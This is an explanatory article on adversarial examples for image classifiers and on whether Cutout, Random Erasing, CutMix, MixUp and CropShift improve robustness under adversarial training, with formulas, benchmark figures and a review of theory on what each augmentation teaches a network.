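# Cutout, Random Erasing, CutMix, MixUp and CropShift as defences against adversarial examples

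## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Even if the classifier is very accurate, someone who knows the network can change its answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers have studied these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, since about 2013. Data augmentation developed separately from this research. It changes training images at random so that a network trains on more varied images than its dataset contains. The five augmentations covered here each take a few lines of code. Cutout and Random Erasing hide a region of the image, CutMix replaces a region with a piece of another image, MixUp blends two whole images, and CropShift crops the image and moves what remains.

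Published results conflict on whether any of these edits makes a classifier harder to fool, and if so which ones. The size of a reported gain depends heavily on the attack used and on which saved copy of the network was tested.

### The threat model

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly classified image *x* as a valid image *z* that the network puts in a different class and whose distance from *x* is at most ε. The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The threat model consists of this limit, the way of measuring distance, and an assumption about what the attacker knows. Most tests assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's full architecture and weights.

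Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The usual limit on an attack there is 8/255 in the L-infinity distance, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker may change all 3,072 numbers that make up an image, but none by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, the usual limit is 4/255. Some papers instead limit the L2 distance, which measures the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change some values much more than others.

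Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated perturbation limit. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The attack needs to be named because it is a search that can miss adversarial examples. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and adding a better attack to the test can lower the measured value but never raise it.

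### One gradient step and many

The simplest attack uses the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Taken with respect to the image, the gradient shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the network's error worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every value by the full limit in the harmful direction:

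$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ is the network's weights, *y* the correct label and *L* the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They explained why so small a change works by considering a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, where the change shifts the output by ε·*m*·*n*. Because ε stays fixed while *n* grows with the size of the image, the shift for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 is about 96*m*. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

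One of their control experiments compared training on FGSM images with training on random noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at a limit of 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on FGSM images cut it to 17.9%. Random noise is as likely to push the output one way as the other, so its effects cancel out on average, whereas an attacker chooses the change to each pixel so that they all push the output the same way. Hiding a patch changes an image much more than adding noise does, but the patch is also random, which is a reason to doubt in advance that such edits could be a sufficient defence on their own.

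Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps in place of one large one. It usually starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

where α is the step size. The projection Π clips every pixel value back to within ε of the original image. Because PGD computes a fresh gradient at each step, it can follow a loss surface that bends. The number after the name gives the steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty.

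### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the limit, that increases the current network's loss the most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice, each step of adversarial training runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Standard training uses unperturbed images and takes roughly a tenth as much computation.

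On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network against seven-step PGD at 8/255. It reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture under standard training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, a range of about ten points depending on the attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that splits the loss into a term for accuracy on clean images and a term that pushes the decision boundary away from them.

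### How a defence can pass a weak test

Ten points is a mild case. When Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images at the full perturbation limit, the networks learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network still resisted the FGSM images it trained on. A weak three-step PGD test was misleading, because it showed robust accuracy rising to 86%. The cosine between the direction of the one-step attack and the direction PGD would take fell from 0.82 to zero. The single step now pointed in a harmless direction, while PGD-10 still found adversarial examples.

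Apparent robustness of this kind, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist, goes by the name of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Several warning signs can be read straight off a results table:

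- a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to gradients does more damage than one with access;
- accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

Defences that transform the image at random at test time are especially prone to the problem. The five augmentations normally act only during training, so the network being tested is deterministic and easier to evaluate carefully.

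Even PGD with many steps can overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein traced its failures to the fixed step size and to the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings for every defence. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls, and one of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

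Croce and Hein then retested 49 published networks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. Soundly trained networks lost less: the network of Mądry and colleagues fell by three points, and one from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) fell from 58% to 53.42%. Losses of three to five points are as large as most gains attributed to augmentation, so a PGD figure from one paper is not comparable with an AutoAttack figure from another.

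RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robustness, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust network reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. On average, their clean accuracy is 7.6 percentage points lower than that of the same or a closely related architecture with standard training.

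### Robust overfitting

Most of the interest in augmentation comes from the tendency of adversarial training to overfit. In standard training, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, and test accuracy seldom suffers. When Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 adversarial training experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the network kept improving on the perturbed training images. They named this robust overfitting. The network saved at the lowest robust test error is called the best checkpoint, and the one saved at the end is called the final checkpoint.

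The pattern held on every dataset they tried. Converted to robust accuracy under PGD, their L-infinity results were:

| Dataset | Limit | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

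The ImageNet figure for the final checkpoint is rough because accuracy swung widely over the last epochs. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor wider networks removed the decline, which also occurred with TRADES. Robust overfitting is different from the sudden collapse that Pan studied, which occurs in one-step training and destroys nearly all robustness. Robust overfitting is slower and also happens with strong attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that PGD training still has the same peak and decline, and presents a two-level training method whose best and last checkpoints perform alike.

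The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out data instead of the final one. Choosing it on the test set would make the robust error look too low, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for the purpose. With a smaller network this gave 46.9% robust error, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, and Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements on adversarial training. Comparisons between a new method's best checkpoint and a baseline's final one are therefore suspect, and papers such as *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) now list results for both checkpoints.

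Weight averaging is a gentler tool. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the program keeps a running average θ′ and uses that average for evaluation. After every training step it computes

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau \cdot \theta' + (1 - \tau) \cdot \theta$$

with a decay rate τ close to 1. At τ = 0.999 the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) brought the technique into adversarial training, where the averaged network reached about 50% robust accuracy early on. It does not cure overfitting. As Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, point out, the older and better weights fade from the average as training goes on, and its robust accuracy sinks too.

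In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images separately. After the learning rate dropped, accuracy on the easy images stayed the same, while accuracy on the perturbed hard images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall. They interpret this as the network memorising the labels of hard images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The effect grew with the perturbation limit.

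Memorisation is expected when a network has too little data, and there was independent evidence of a shortage. Earlier theoretical work had concluded that adversarial training needs more data than standard training, and when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 extra images with machine-assigned labels, robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappeared. Augmentation seemed to offer some of this benefit without collecting more images. *AROID* (2023) argues that more varied edits enlarge the effective training set and that harder images are more difficult to overfit, but that images too hard for the network to fit will lower both clean and robust accuracy. The findings of Lee and colleagues suggest that an edit which stops the network from memorising one image may also turn another, easy image into a hard one. Early results were discouraging, as Rice and colleagues found that neither Cutout nor MixUp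 improved on early stopping.

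## What the five operations do to an image and its label

All five operations, and the baseline they build on, edit a training image each time the program loads it, with new random choices. This section compares them on one CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. The photograph has 32 rows of 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, and each pixel has three colour values. The image's label is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for "ship" and a 0 for every other class. CutMix and MixUp also need a second image, here a photograph of a frog.

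### Pad-and-crop, the baseline

*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes the standard recipe for CIFAR images. The program adds a border of 4 zero-valued pixels on every side, which makes the ship picture 40 by 40, and then crops the result to a 32 by 32 window at a random position. It also mirrors the image left to right half the time.

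Pad-and-crop shifts the image by up to four pixels along each axis. If the window sits three columns to the right of centre, the ship moves three columns to the left. The image loses its three leftmost columns and gains three blank ones at the right edge. With nine possible horizontal positions and nine vertical ones, pad-and-crop can produce 81 different outputs from one image, including the unchanged image but not counting the mirroring. The largest shift, four pixels along both axes, removes 240 of the 1,024 pixels, or 23.4%. The average loss is 13.4%.

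Cropping is a modest edit, but it substantially improves clean accuracy. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of edits. It reached 88.7% with no augmentation, 93.7% with cropping, 91.7% with mirroring and 94.8% with both. Cropping alone added five points, several times the gain that any of the newer operations adds on top.

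### Cutout

Cutout blanks out one square window of fixed size. In symbols,

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x$$

where *x* is the image, *M* is a grid holding 0 inside the window and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The label does not change, so a ship with a hole in it still counts as a full ship.

DeVries and Taylor normalise the data before applying the Cutout mask, which sets pixels to zero. They subtract the dataset's mean colour and divide by the standard deviation. Zero then represents the mean colour, so the hole is a grey patch that barely changes the statistics the network computes over each batch. Applying the same mask to raw pixel values produces a black square instead.

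To place the window, the program picks any pixel as the centre and covers the area around it, even if part of the window falls outside the picture. The Cutout function in extorch, a code library for PyTorch, runs the window from eight pixels before the centre to eight pixels after it and clips it at the border. On the ship image, a 16 by 16 window has these effects:

- If the window lies fully inside the image, it hides 256 pixels, or 25%.
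- If its centre is the top-left pixel, only an 8 by 8 remainder lands on the image, and it hides 64 pixels, or 6.25%.
- Averaged over all 1,024 centres, it hides 196 pixels, or 19%. Only 28% of the centres keep the whole window inside.

DeVries and Taylor found that letting the Cutout square extend past the image's edge was critical to good performance. They think the network needs some training images with most of the content visible. Keeping the square inside the image and applying Cutout to only half of the images worked about equally well. They first tried a more elaborate method that covered the regions that most strongly activated the network, but dropped it because a random square did just as well.

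The side length of the window is the only setting. DeVries and Taylor tuned it on a held-out tenth of the training images. Accuracy rose with window size up to an optimum and then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. They settled on 16 by 16 for CIFAR-10, 8 by 8 for CIFAR-100 and 20 by 20 for SVHN. They attribute the smaller window on CIFAR-100 to the fine distinctions between its hundred classes, which depend on small details that the surrounding context cannot replace. The best size under adversarial training also depends on the network.

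### Random Erasing

Random Erasing, which appeared in the same month as Cutout, varies almost everything that Cutout fixes. The program leaves the image alone with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise it draws the area *S*ₑ of a rectangle as a share of the image area, draws an aspect ratio *r*ₑ (height divided by width), and computes

$$H_e = \sqrt{S_e \cdot r_e}, \qquad W_e = \sqrt{S_e / r_e}$$

Random Erasing picks a random area, aspect ratio and top-left corner for the rectangle it will erase. If the rectangle extends beyond the image, the program picks all three again. The label stays the same.

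Zhong and colleagues use *p* = 0.5, areas from 2% to 40% of the image and aspect ratios from 0.3 to 3.33. On the ship image, the erased area ranges from about 20 to about 410 pixels. If the program draws an area of 25% and an aspect ratio of 1, it erases a 16 by 16 square, the same as a Cutout window that lies fully inside the image. With a ratio of 3, it erases a strip about 28 pixels tall and 9 wide.

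Random Erasing is milder than its settings suggest because the rectangle must fit inside the image. A 20 by 20 square fits at only about one in seven random corner positions, so the program discards large rectangles much more often than small ones. The midpoint of the area range is 21%, but the squares that fit average close to 16%. Random Erasing also leaves half of the images untouched, which serves the same purpose as the overflow in Cutout.

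The choice of fill for the erased rectangle matters a little. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, all four fills lowered the test error, from 5.17% without erasing to 4.31% with a separate random value for each pixel, 4.35% with a mean colour, 4.62% with black and 4.85% with white. The gap between random values and the mean colour is smaller than the variation between runs.

The shape of the damage matters more. Zhong and colleagues also scattered random values over individual pixels instead of filling one block, and the error rose to 6.52% with 40% of the pixels affected. Scattered noise leaves every part of the ship partly visible but spoils its fine detail, whereas a block removes some parts completely and leaves the rest intact.

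### CutMix

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that blank or noisy patches waste training pixels. Their alternative fills the hole with the same region of another training image and changes the label to match:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B$$

Here *x*_A is the ship, *x*_B the frog, and *y*_A and *y*_B their labels. The mixing weight λ is the share of the picture that stays ship. At the usual setting every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The program picks a random centre and cuts a patch with sides

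$$r_w = W\sqrt{1-\lambda}, \qquad r_h = H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$$

where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the image. The patch therefore covers a share 1 − λ of the picture. If λ is 0.75, the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the patch is 16 by 16. The program copies those 256 frog pixels to the same place in the ship picture, and the label becomes 0.75 ship and 0.25 frog. This is a soft label, because it spreads the probability over more than one class.

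As in Cutout, the patch can hang over the edge. If its centre falls exactly on a corner of the image, only an 8 by 8 piece of frog remains, which is 6.25% of the picture. The pseudocode of Yun and colleagues therefore recomputes λ from the pixels actually replaced, and in this case the label becomes 0.9375 ship and 0.0625 frog. As a result, the final λ no longer follows the distribution it was drawn from, according to a comment in MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.cutmix.cutmix*. The patch would cover half of the picture on average if it always fitted, but clipping reduces this to about 32%.

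Without the label correction, the network trains on wrong labels, and Yun and colleagues showed that much of CutMix's benefit comes from the corrected label. On CIFAR-100, their network had a test error of 16.45% without CutMix and 14.47% with it. When they pasted the patch but gave the image only the label of its larger part, the error was 15.89%, so most of the gain disappeared. A fixed 50/50 label gave 15.17%. Keeping the patch at 16 by 16 pixels instead of varying its size gave 14.97%.

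Implementations differ in how often they apply CutMix, so a paper that gives only the method's name doesn't specify the frequency. The pseudocode of Yun and colleagues mixes every batch. Landgraf and Ulrich (2026), in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, applied CutMix to half of their training images and attributed that choice to the original method.

### MixUp

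MixUp works as if one image were a transparent sheet laid over the other. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j$$

MixUp uses the same label formula as CutMix, but it blends the two images at every pixel, with weights λ and 1 − λ. If a pixel of sky above the ship has the colour values (100, 160, 220) and the frog picture has (60, 90, 40) in the same place, then with λ = 0.75 the new red value is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90. The full blended pixel is (90, 142.5, 175), which occurs in neither photograph. With the same λ, CutMix would have kept (100, 160, 220) or replaced it with (60, 90, 40).

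Blending also weakens contrast. If two neighbouring ship pixels differ by 100 and the frog picture has the same value at both, they differ by 75 after blending. The ship's edges all remain but are fainter, and faint frog edges cross the ship.

The weight λ comes from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. MixUp uses the symmetric kind, written Beta(α, α), in which the likelihood of a value is proportional to (λ(1 − λ))^(α−1). The single setting α therefore controls how thorough the blending is:

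| α | Typical values of λ | Resulting images |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | almost exactly 0 or 1 | ordinary training images |
| 0.2 | within 0.1 of either end about two-thirds of the time | mostly one image with a faint trace of another |
| 1 | every value equally likely | everything from pure images to even blends |
| 32 | between 0.44 and 0.56 about two-thirds of the time | nearly even averages of two images |

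Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, while large values caused underfitting, where the network cannot fit even its training images. Very strong mixing did help when they deliberately corrupted the training labels. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, α = 32 gave a best test error of 11.3%, compared with 18.8% for standard training.

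In practice the program blends each batch with a shuffled copy of itself. Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, training on the soft label is the same as weighting two ordinary losses:

$$L(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) = \lambda \, L(\tilde{x}, y_i) + (1 - \lambda) \, L(\tilde{x}, y_j)$$

CutMix code can use the same formula. Zhang and colleagues got no further gain from blending three or more images, or from blending only images of the same class.

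They also separated the effect of blending the pictures from that of blending the labels, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The lowest error with standard training was 5.18%. Blending the pictures but keeping only the label of the dominant image left it almost unchanged at 5.17%. Softening the labels of ordinary images, by giving every wrong class a small share of the probability, gave 5.02%. MixUp, which blends both pictures and labels, reached 4.24%. Together with the similar result for CutMix, this suggests that the two operations work mainly by tying the label to the proportions of the picture. It also means that their effect on a network is hard to predict from the pictures alone.

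### CropShift

CropShift is the newest of the five and the only one that came out of research on adversarial training. Li and Spratling (2023) designed it in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* to replace pad-and-crop. They argue that pad-and-crop is uneven in strength, because the same setting sometimes removes four rows and four columns and sometimes nothing. They also argue that it offers little variety, because the crop determines the shift. Removing three columns on the left, for example, always moves the picture three columns to the left.

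CropShift makes two separate choices, what to cut off and where to put the rest. Its strength *N* is the total number of rows and columns to remove. With *N* = 8, the ship image goes through these steps:

1. Split the 8 lines between columns and rows. Suppose the draw gives 3 columns and 5 rows, so that a rectangle 29 pixels wide and 27 tall remains.
2. Choose the edges that lose them. Suppose 1 column goes from the left and 2 from the right, and 4 rows go from the top and 1 from the bottom.
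3. Create a blank 32 by 32 image.
4. Paste the rectangle at a random position where it fits. There are 4 possible horizontal positions and 6 vertical ones. Suppose it lands against the right and top edges.

The ship has now moved two columns to the right and four rows up, leaving three blank columns on the left and five blank rows at the bottom. The rectangle has 783 of the original 1,024 pixels, so the image has lost 23.5%. Other ways of splitting the eight lines between rows and columns lose almost the same amount, from 23.4% for four of each to 25% for all rows or all columns. Pad-and-crop lacks this control over strength, and its loss ranges from 0% to 23.4%.

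The number of possible outputs is much larger too. If the program removes *c* columns and 8 − *c* rows, there are (*c* + 1)(9 − *c*) ways to choose the edges and just as many places to paste the rectangle. The split into 3 columns and 5 rows therefore allows 24 × 24 = 576 outputs. Adding up all nine splits gives

$$\sum_{c=0}^{8} (c+1)^2 (9-c)^2 = 3{,}333$$

compared with 81 for pad-and-crop. The comparison is between one strength of CropShift and the whole range of pad-and-crop, and in practice Li and Spratling draw the strength at random as well, for example between 1 and 10 for an 18-layer network.

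The count of 3,333 follows their description in words, where the lines removed from the four sides only have to add up to *N*. Their pseudocode gives something slightly different. It relies on a function randi(*N*), which returns a whole number from 0 up to but not including *N*. Read literally, it has three side effects:

- The number of removed columns can never reach 8, although the number of removed rows can.
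- At least one of the removed columns always comes from the right edge, and at least one of the removed rows from the bottom. The pasted rectangle can never touch the right or bottom edge either, so the example above, which ends at the right edge, could not occur.
- If the draw gives 0 columns, the next call is randi(0), which has no valid answer. At strength 1 this happens every time.

Taken literally, the pseudocode's ranges allow only 1,092 outputs at a strength of 8, excluding the undefined case. An implementation should include the upper limit in each draw, which restores the behaviour described in the text.

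### Clean accuracy in the original papers

The four older operations were designed to improve standard training, and the papers that introduced them mainly measured clean accuracy. The table gives each paper's baseline and result. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers, and PyramidNet-200 has 200 layers.

| Operation | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | WRN-28-10 | 96.13% → 96.92% | 81.20% → 81.59% |
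| Random Erasing | WRN-28-10 | 96.20% → 96.92% | 81.51% → 82.27% |
| MixUp | WRN-28-10 | 96.2% → 97.3% | 80.6% → 82.5% |
| CutMix | PyramidNet-200 | 96.15% → 97.12% | 83.55% → 85.53% |

On CIFAR-10, all the gains are about one percentage point or less, from baselines already above 96%. CutMix and MixUp each gain close to two points on CIFAR-100.

A fairer comparison uses the same network for every method. On CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues measured accuracies of 96.90% for Cutout, 96.91% for MixUp and 97.12% for CutMix, so the choice made little difference. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network trained for 300 epochs, the baseline reached 76.3%, Cutout 77.1%, MixUp 77.4% and CutMix 78.6%. On CIFAR-100, Cutout reached 83.47%, slightly below the baseline. However, they used a 16 by 16 window, while DeVries and Taylor had chosen 8 by 8 for that dataset, so Cutout could probably have done better.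 All these numbers are the best that each network reached during training, so they slightly overstate every method's accuracy.

The gain from MixUp also depends on training time. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved a 50-layer network on ImageNet by 0.2 points after 90 epochs and 1.5 points after 200, while the baseline did not benefit from the extra epochs. Comparisons after short training runs can therefore underestimate the gain from mixing.

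Landgraf and Ulrich tested CutMix on semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. It improved the standard accuracy score for only three of six networks, but it usually made the networks' uncertainty estimates more useful.

CropShift has no comparable result because Li and Spratling tested it only in adversarial training. They replaced pad-and-crop with CropShift in a longer sequence of edits. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 83.74% to 83.96%, which is less than the variation between their runs. With weight averaging, it rose from 83.11% to 84.18%.

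### The operations side by side

The operations also differ in whether they preserve local texture, the fine pattern that neighbouring pixels form. Cropping and cutting leave it intact in the parts of the image that remain. CutMix keeps the texture of both images and adds a sharp seam between them. Only MixUp disrupts local texture, because every small area of a blended image contains two overlapping patterns at reduced contrast. Yun and colleagues call such images locally ambiguous and unnatural.

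| Operation | What it removes | What replaces it | Does the label change? | Does local texture survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | up to 4 rows and 4 columns at the edges | blank border opposite the cut | no | yes |
| Cutout | one square of fixed size, sometimes cut off by the border | mean colour | no | yes, outside the square |
| Random Erasing | one rectangle of random size and shape, in half of the images | random pixel values or a mean colour | no | yes, outside the rectangle |
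| CutMix | one rectangle of random size | the same region of another image | yes, in proportion to area | yes, in both parts |
| MixUp | no region, but all contrast weakens | a faint copy of another image everywhere | yes, in proportion to the blend | no |
| CropShift | a fixed total of rows and columns at the edges | blank border, placed independently of the cut | no | yes |

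## What each operation teaches a network to rely on

Two classifiers can be equally accurate on clean images while relying on different features. One may recognise a dog almost entirely by its head, while another also uses the legs, fur and outline. This difference may matter to an attacker, who has to overturn whatever evidence the network relies on. Researchers have measured some effects of these operations on trained networks and proved others for networks far simpler than those in use. Several popular explanations are still conjecture.

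### Hiding a region

DeVries and Taylor designed Cutout to prepare networks for partly hidden objects. An early version covered the regions that activated the network most strongly, often heads, legs or wheels, to push it towards less prominent features. Dropout, an older technique, switches off random units inside the network, so a feature missing from one internal map may remain in another. Cutout removes the region from the input image, so no layer receives anything from it and the network has to classify the image from what surrounds the hole.

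"Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout" compares two 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with Cutout (3.89% test error) and one without (4.94%). At three depths, it measures the strength of each unit's response, averages it over the test images and sorts the units by strength. In the shallow layers, responses were generally stronger with Cutout. In the deeper layers, more units were active in the tail of the distribution. The paper concludes that the Cutout network bases its predictions on a wider variety of features.

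The measurement only partly supports that conclusion. It compares a single pair of networks, and the results appear only as plots. A network can also respond strongly to a feature without relying on it, because the next layer can multiply that response by a weight close to zero. A more direct test is to remove evidence from the image and check whether the network's answer changes.

Yun and colleagues ran such a test on 50-layer residual networks trained on ImageNet. They blanked either a central square or everything outside it, and varied the square's width from zero to the full 224 pixels. Networks trained with Cutout or CutMix made far fewer errors than the baseline in both cases, while MixUp helped only marginally. CutMix nearly matched Cutout, although its training images never contained a blank hole. This is good evidence that both operations teach a network to recognise an object from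 part of it. An L-infinity attack, however, leaves every part of the object visible and changes all of them slightly.

### Rare features and memorised noise

Why should hiding one part of an image help a network learn the others? Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, give an answer that they can prove, for artificial data and a very small network. Each artificial image has a label, +1 or −1, and consists of at least eight patches, which they fill as follows:

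1. One patch holds a feature that identifies the class. Each class has several features, some common, some rare and some extremely rare, and each image gets exactly one.
2. Another patch holds strong random noise, along with a faint copy of a common feature from a randomly chosen class. This is the dominant noise.
3. All remaining patches hold weaker random noise, the background noise.

For the label "cat", a common feature might be the face and a rare one the tail. The network has two filters, one for each class. It applies both filters to every patch, passes the results through a slightly nonlinear activation function, and adds them up.

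The network can fit a training image by learning its feature, which also works on new images, or by memorising that image's particular noise, which is useless elsewhere. Early in training, it learns a feature faster when more training images contain it, and memorises a noise patch faster when the noise is stronger. Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and noise strengths so that the network picks up common features fastest, followed by dominant noise, rare features, background noise and extremely rare features, with wide gaps between the speeds.

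In plain training, the network quickly learns the common features, then fits the images with rarer features by memorising their dominant noise. This makes the loss and gradient on those images tiny, so the network learns almost nothing about their real features, even if training continues for much longer.

Cutout removes a fixed number of patches, fewer than half, so some of the resulting copies of an image lose the dominant noise but keep the feature. Only background noise remains alongside the feature in those copies, which lets the network learn rare features. It still fails to learn extremely rare ones, because too many patches contain background noise for Cutout to remove them all.

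The label of a CutMix image depends only on how many patches came from each source. Oh and Yun prove that, where the CutMix loss is lowest, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output, however rare its feature or strong its noise. The network therefore has to learn even extremely rare features. It also has to memorise the noise, and they warn that this could hurt performance on real images.

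All three methods classify the original training images perfectly. On new images, the network guesses when it has not learned the feature, and half of those guesses are right. The last column applies the resulting formulas to the frequencies in Oh and Yun's simulation (80% common, 15% rare and 5% extremely rare).

| Training | Features learned | Test accuracy in theory | At 80%, 15% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
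| Plain | common | 1 − ½(share of rare + share of extremely rare) | 90% |
| Cutout | common, rare | 1 − ½(share of extremely rare) | 97.5% |
| CutMix | all | almost 1 | almost 100% |

The simulation used three patches, 300 images and noise levels that did not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, yet the three methods learned the same features as in the theory. Versions with ten filters per class gave the same pattern.

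This model still differs greatly from real photographs. Every feature fits exactly inside one patch, and cuts always follow patch borders. The proof assumes that there are far fewer images than values in a patch. The theorems also cover only clean accuracy, and the model includes no attacker.

Oh and Yun compared the theory with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 95.16% with pad-and-crop and mirroring alone, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix. This order matches the prediction, but it would also fit many other explanations.

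A second experiment tested for rare features more directly by training the same networks on a tenth of the training images and examining their mistakes on the other nine-tenths. Each image had a published score for how typical it is of its class, with lower scores meaning harder images. The misclassified images averaged 0.687 for plain training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. The images that only the augmented networks classified correctly included frogs of unusual colours.

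These differences are small, and any improvement in accuracy could produce them. As a network becomes more accurate, the easier mistakes usually disappear first, so the remaining ones are harder. A stricter comparison would match the networks on accuracy before comparing their errors.

Oh and Yun cite a 2023 analysis of MixUp by Zou and colleagues, which used a similar model. MixUp also helped the network learn rarer features, but the benefit arose early in training, whereas CutMix's seems to arise late. If this also holds in real networks, stopping early would preserve more of MixUp's effect than of CutMix's.

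None of these analyses, the latest from 2024, covers Random Erasing or CropShift, so the following claims about them are inferences. Random Erasing should behave much like Cutout, since the argument only requires that some copies of an image lose their dominant noise. It fills the rectangle with new random values each time, so the network cannot memorise them. CropShift removes only rows and columns at the edges, so it can hide distracting background there but nothing in the centre. The theory cannot explain the effect of shifting, because the network in the model adds up its patches regardless of their order, so moving them would change nothing.

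### Where trained networks find the object

Another way to study reliance is with class activation maps, heat maps that show how much each location in an image contributed to the score of a given class. Yun and colleagues present such maps for a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle. With Cutout, the heat spreads to less distinctive parts such as the belly. With MixUp, it is diffuse and muddled, and with CutMix, the heat for each breed falls on that breed's own region.

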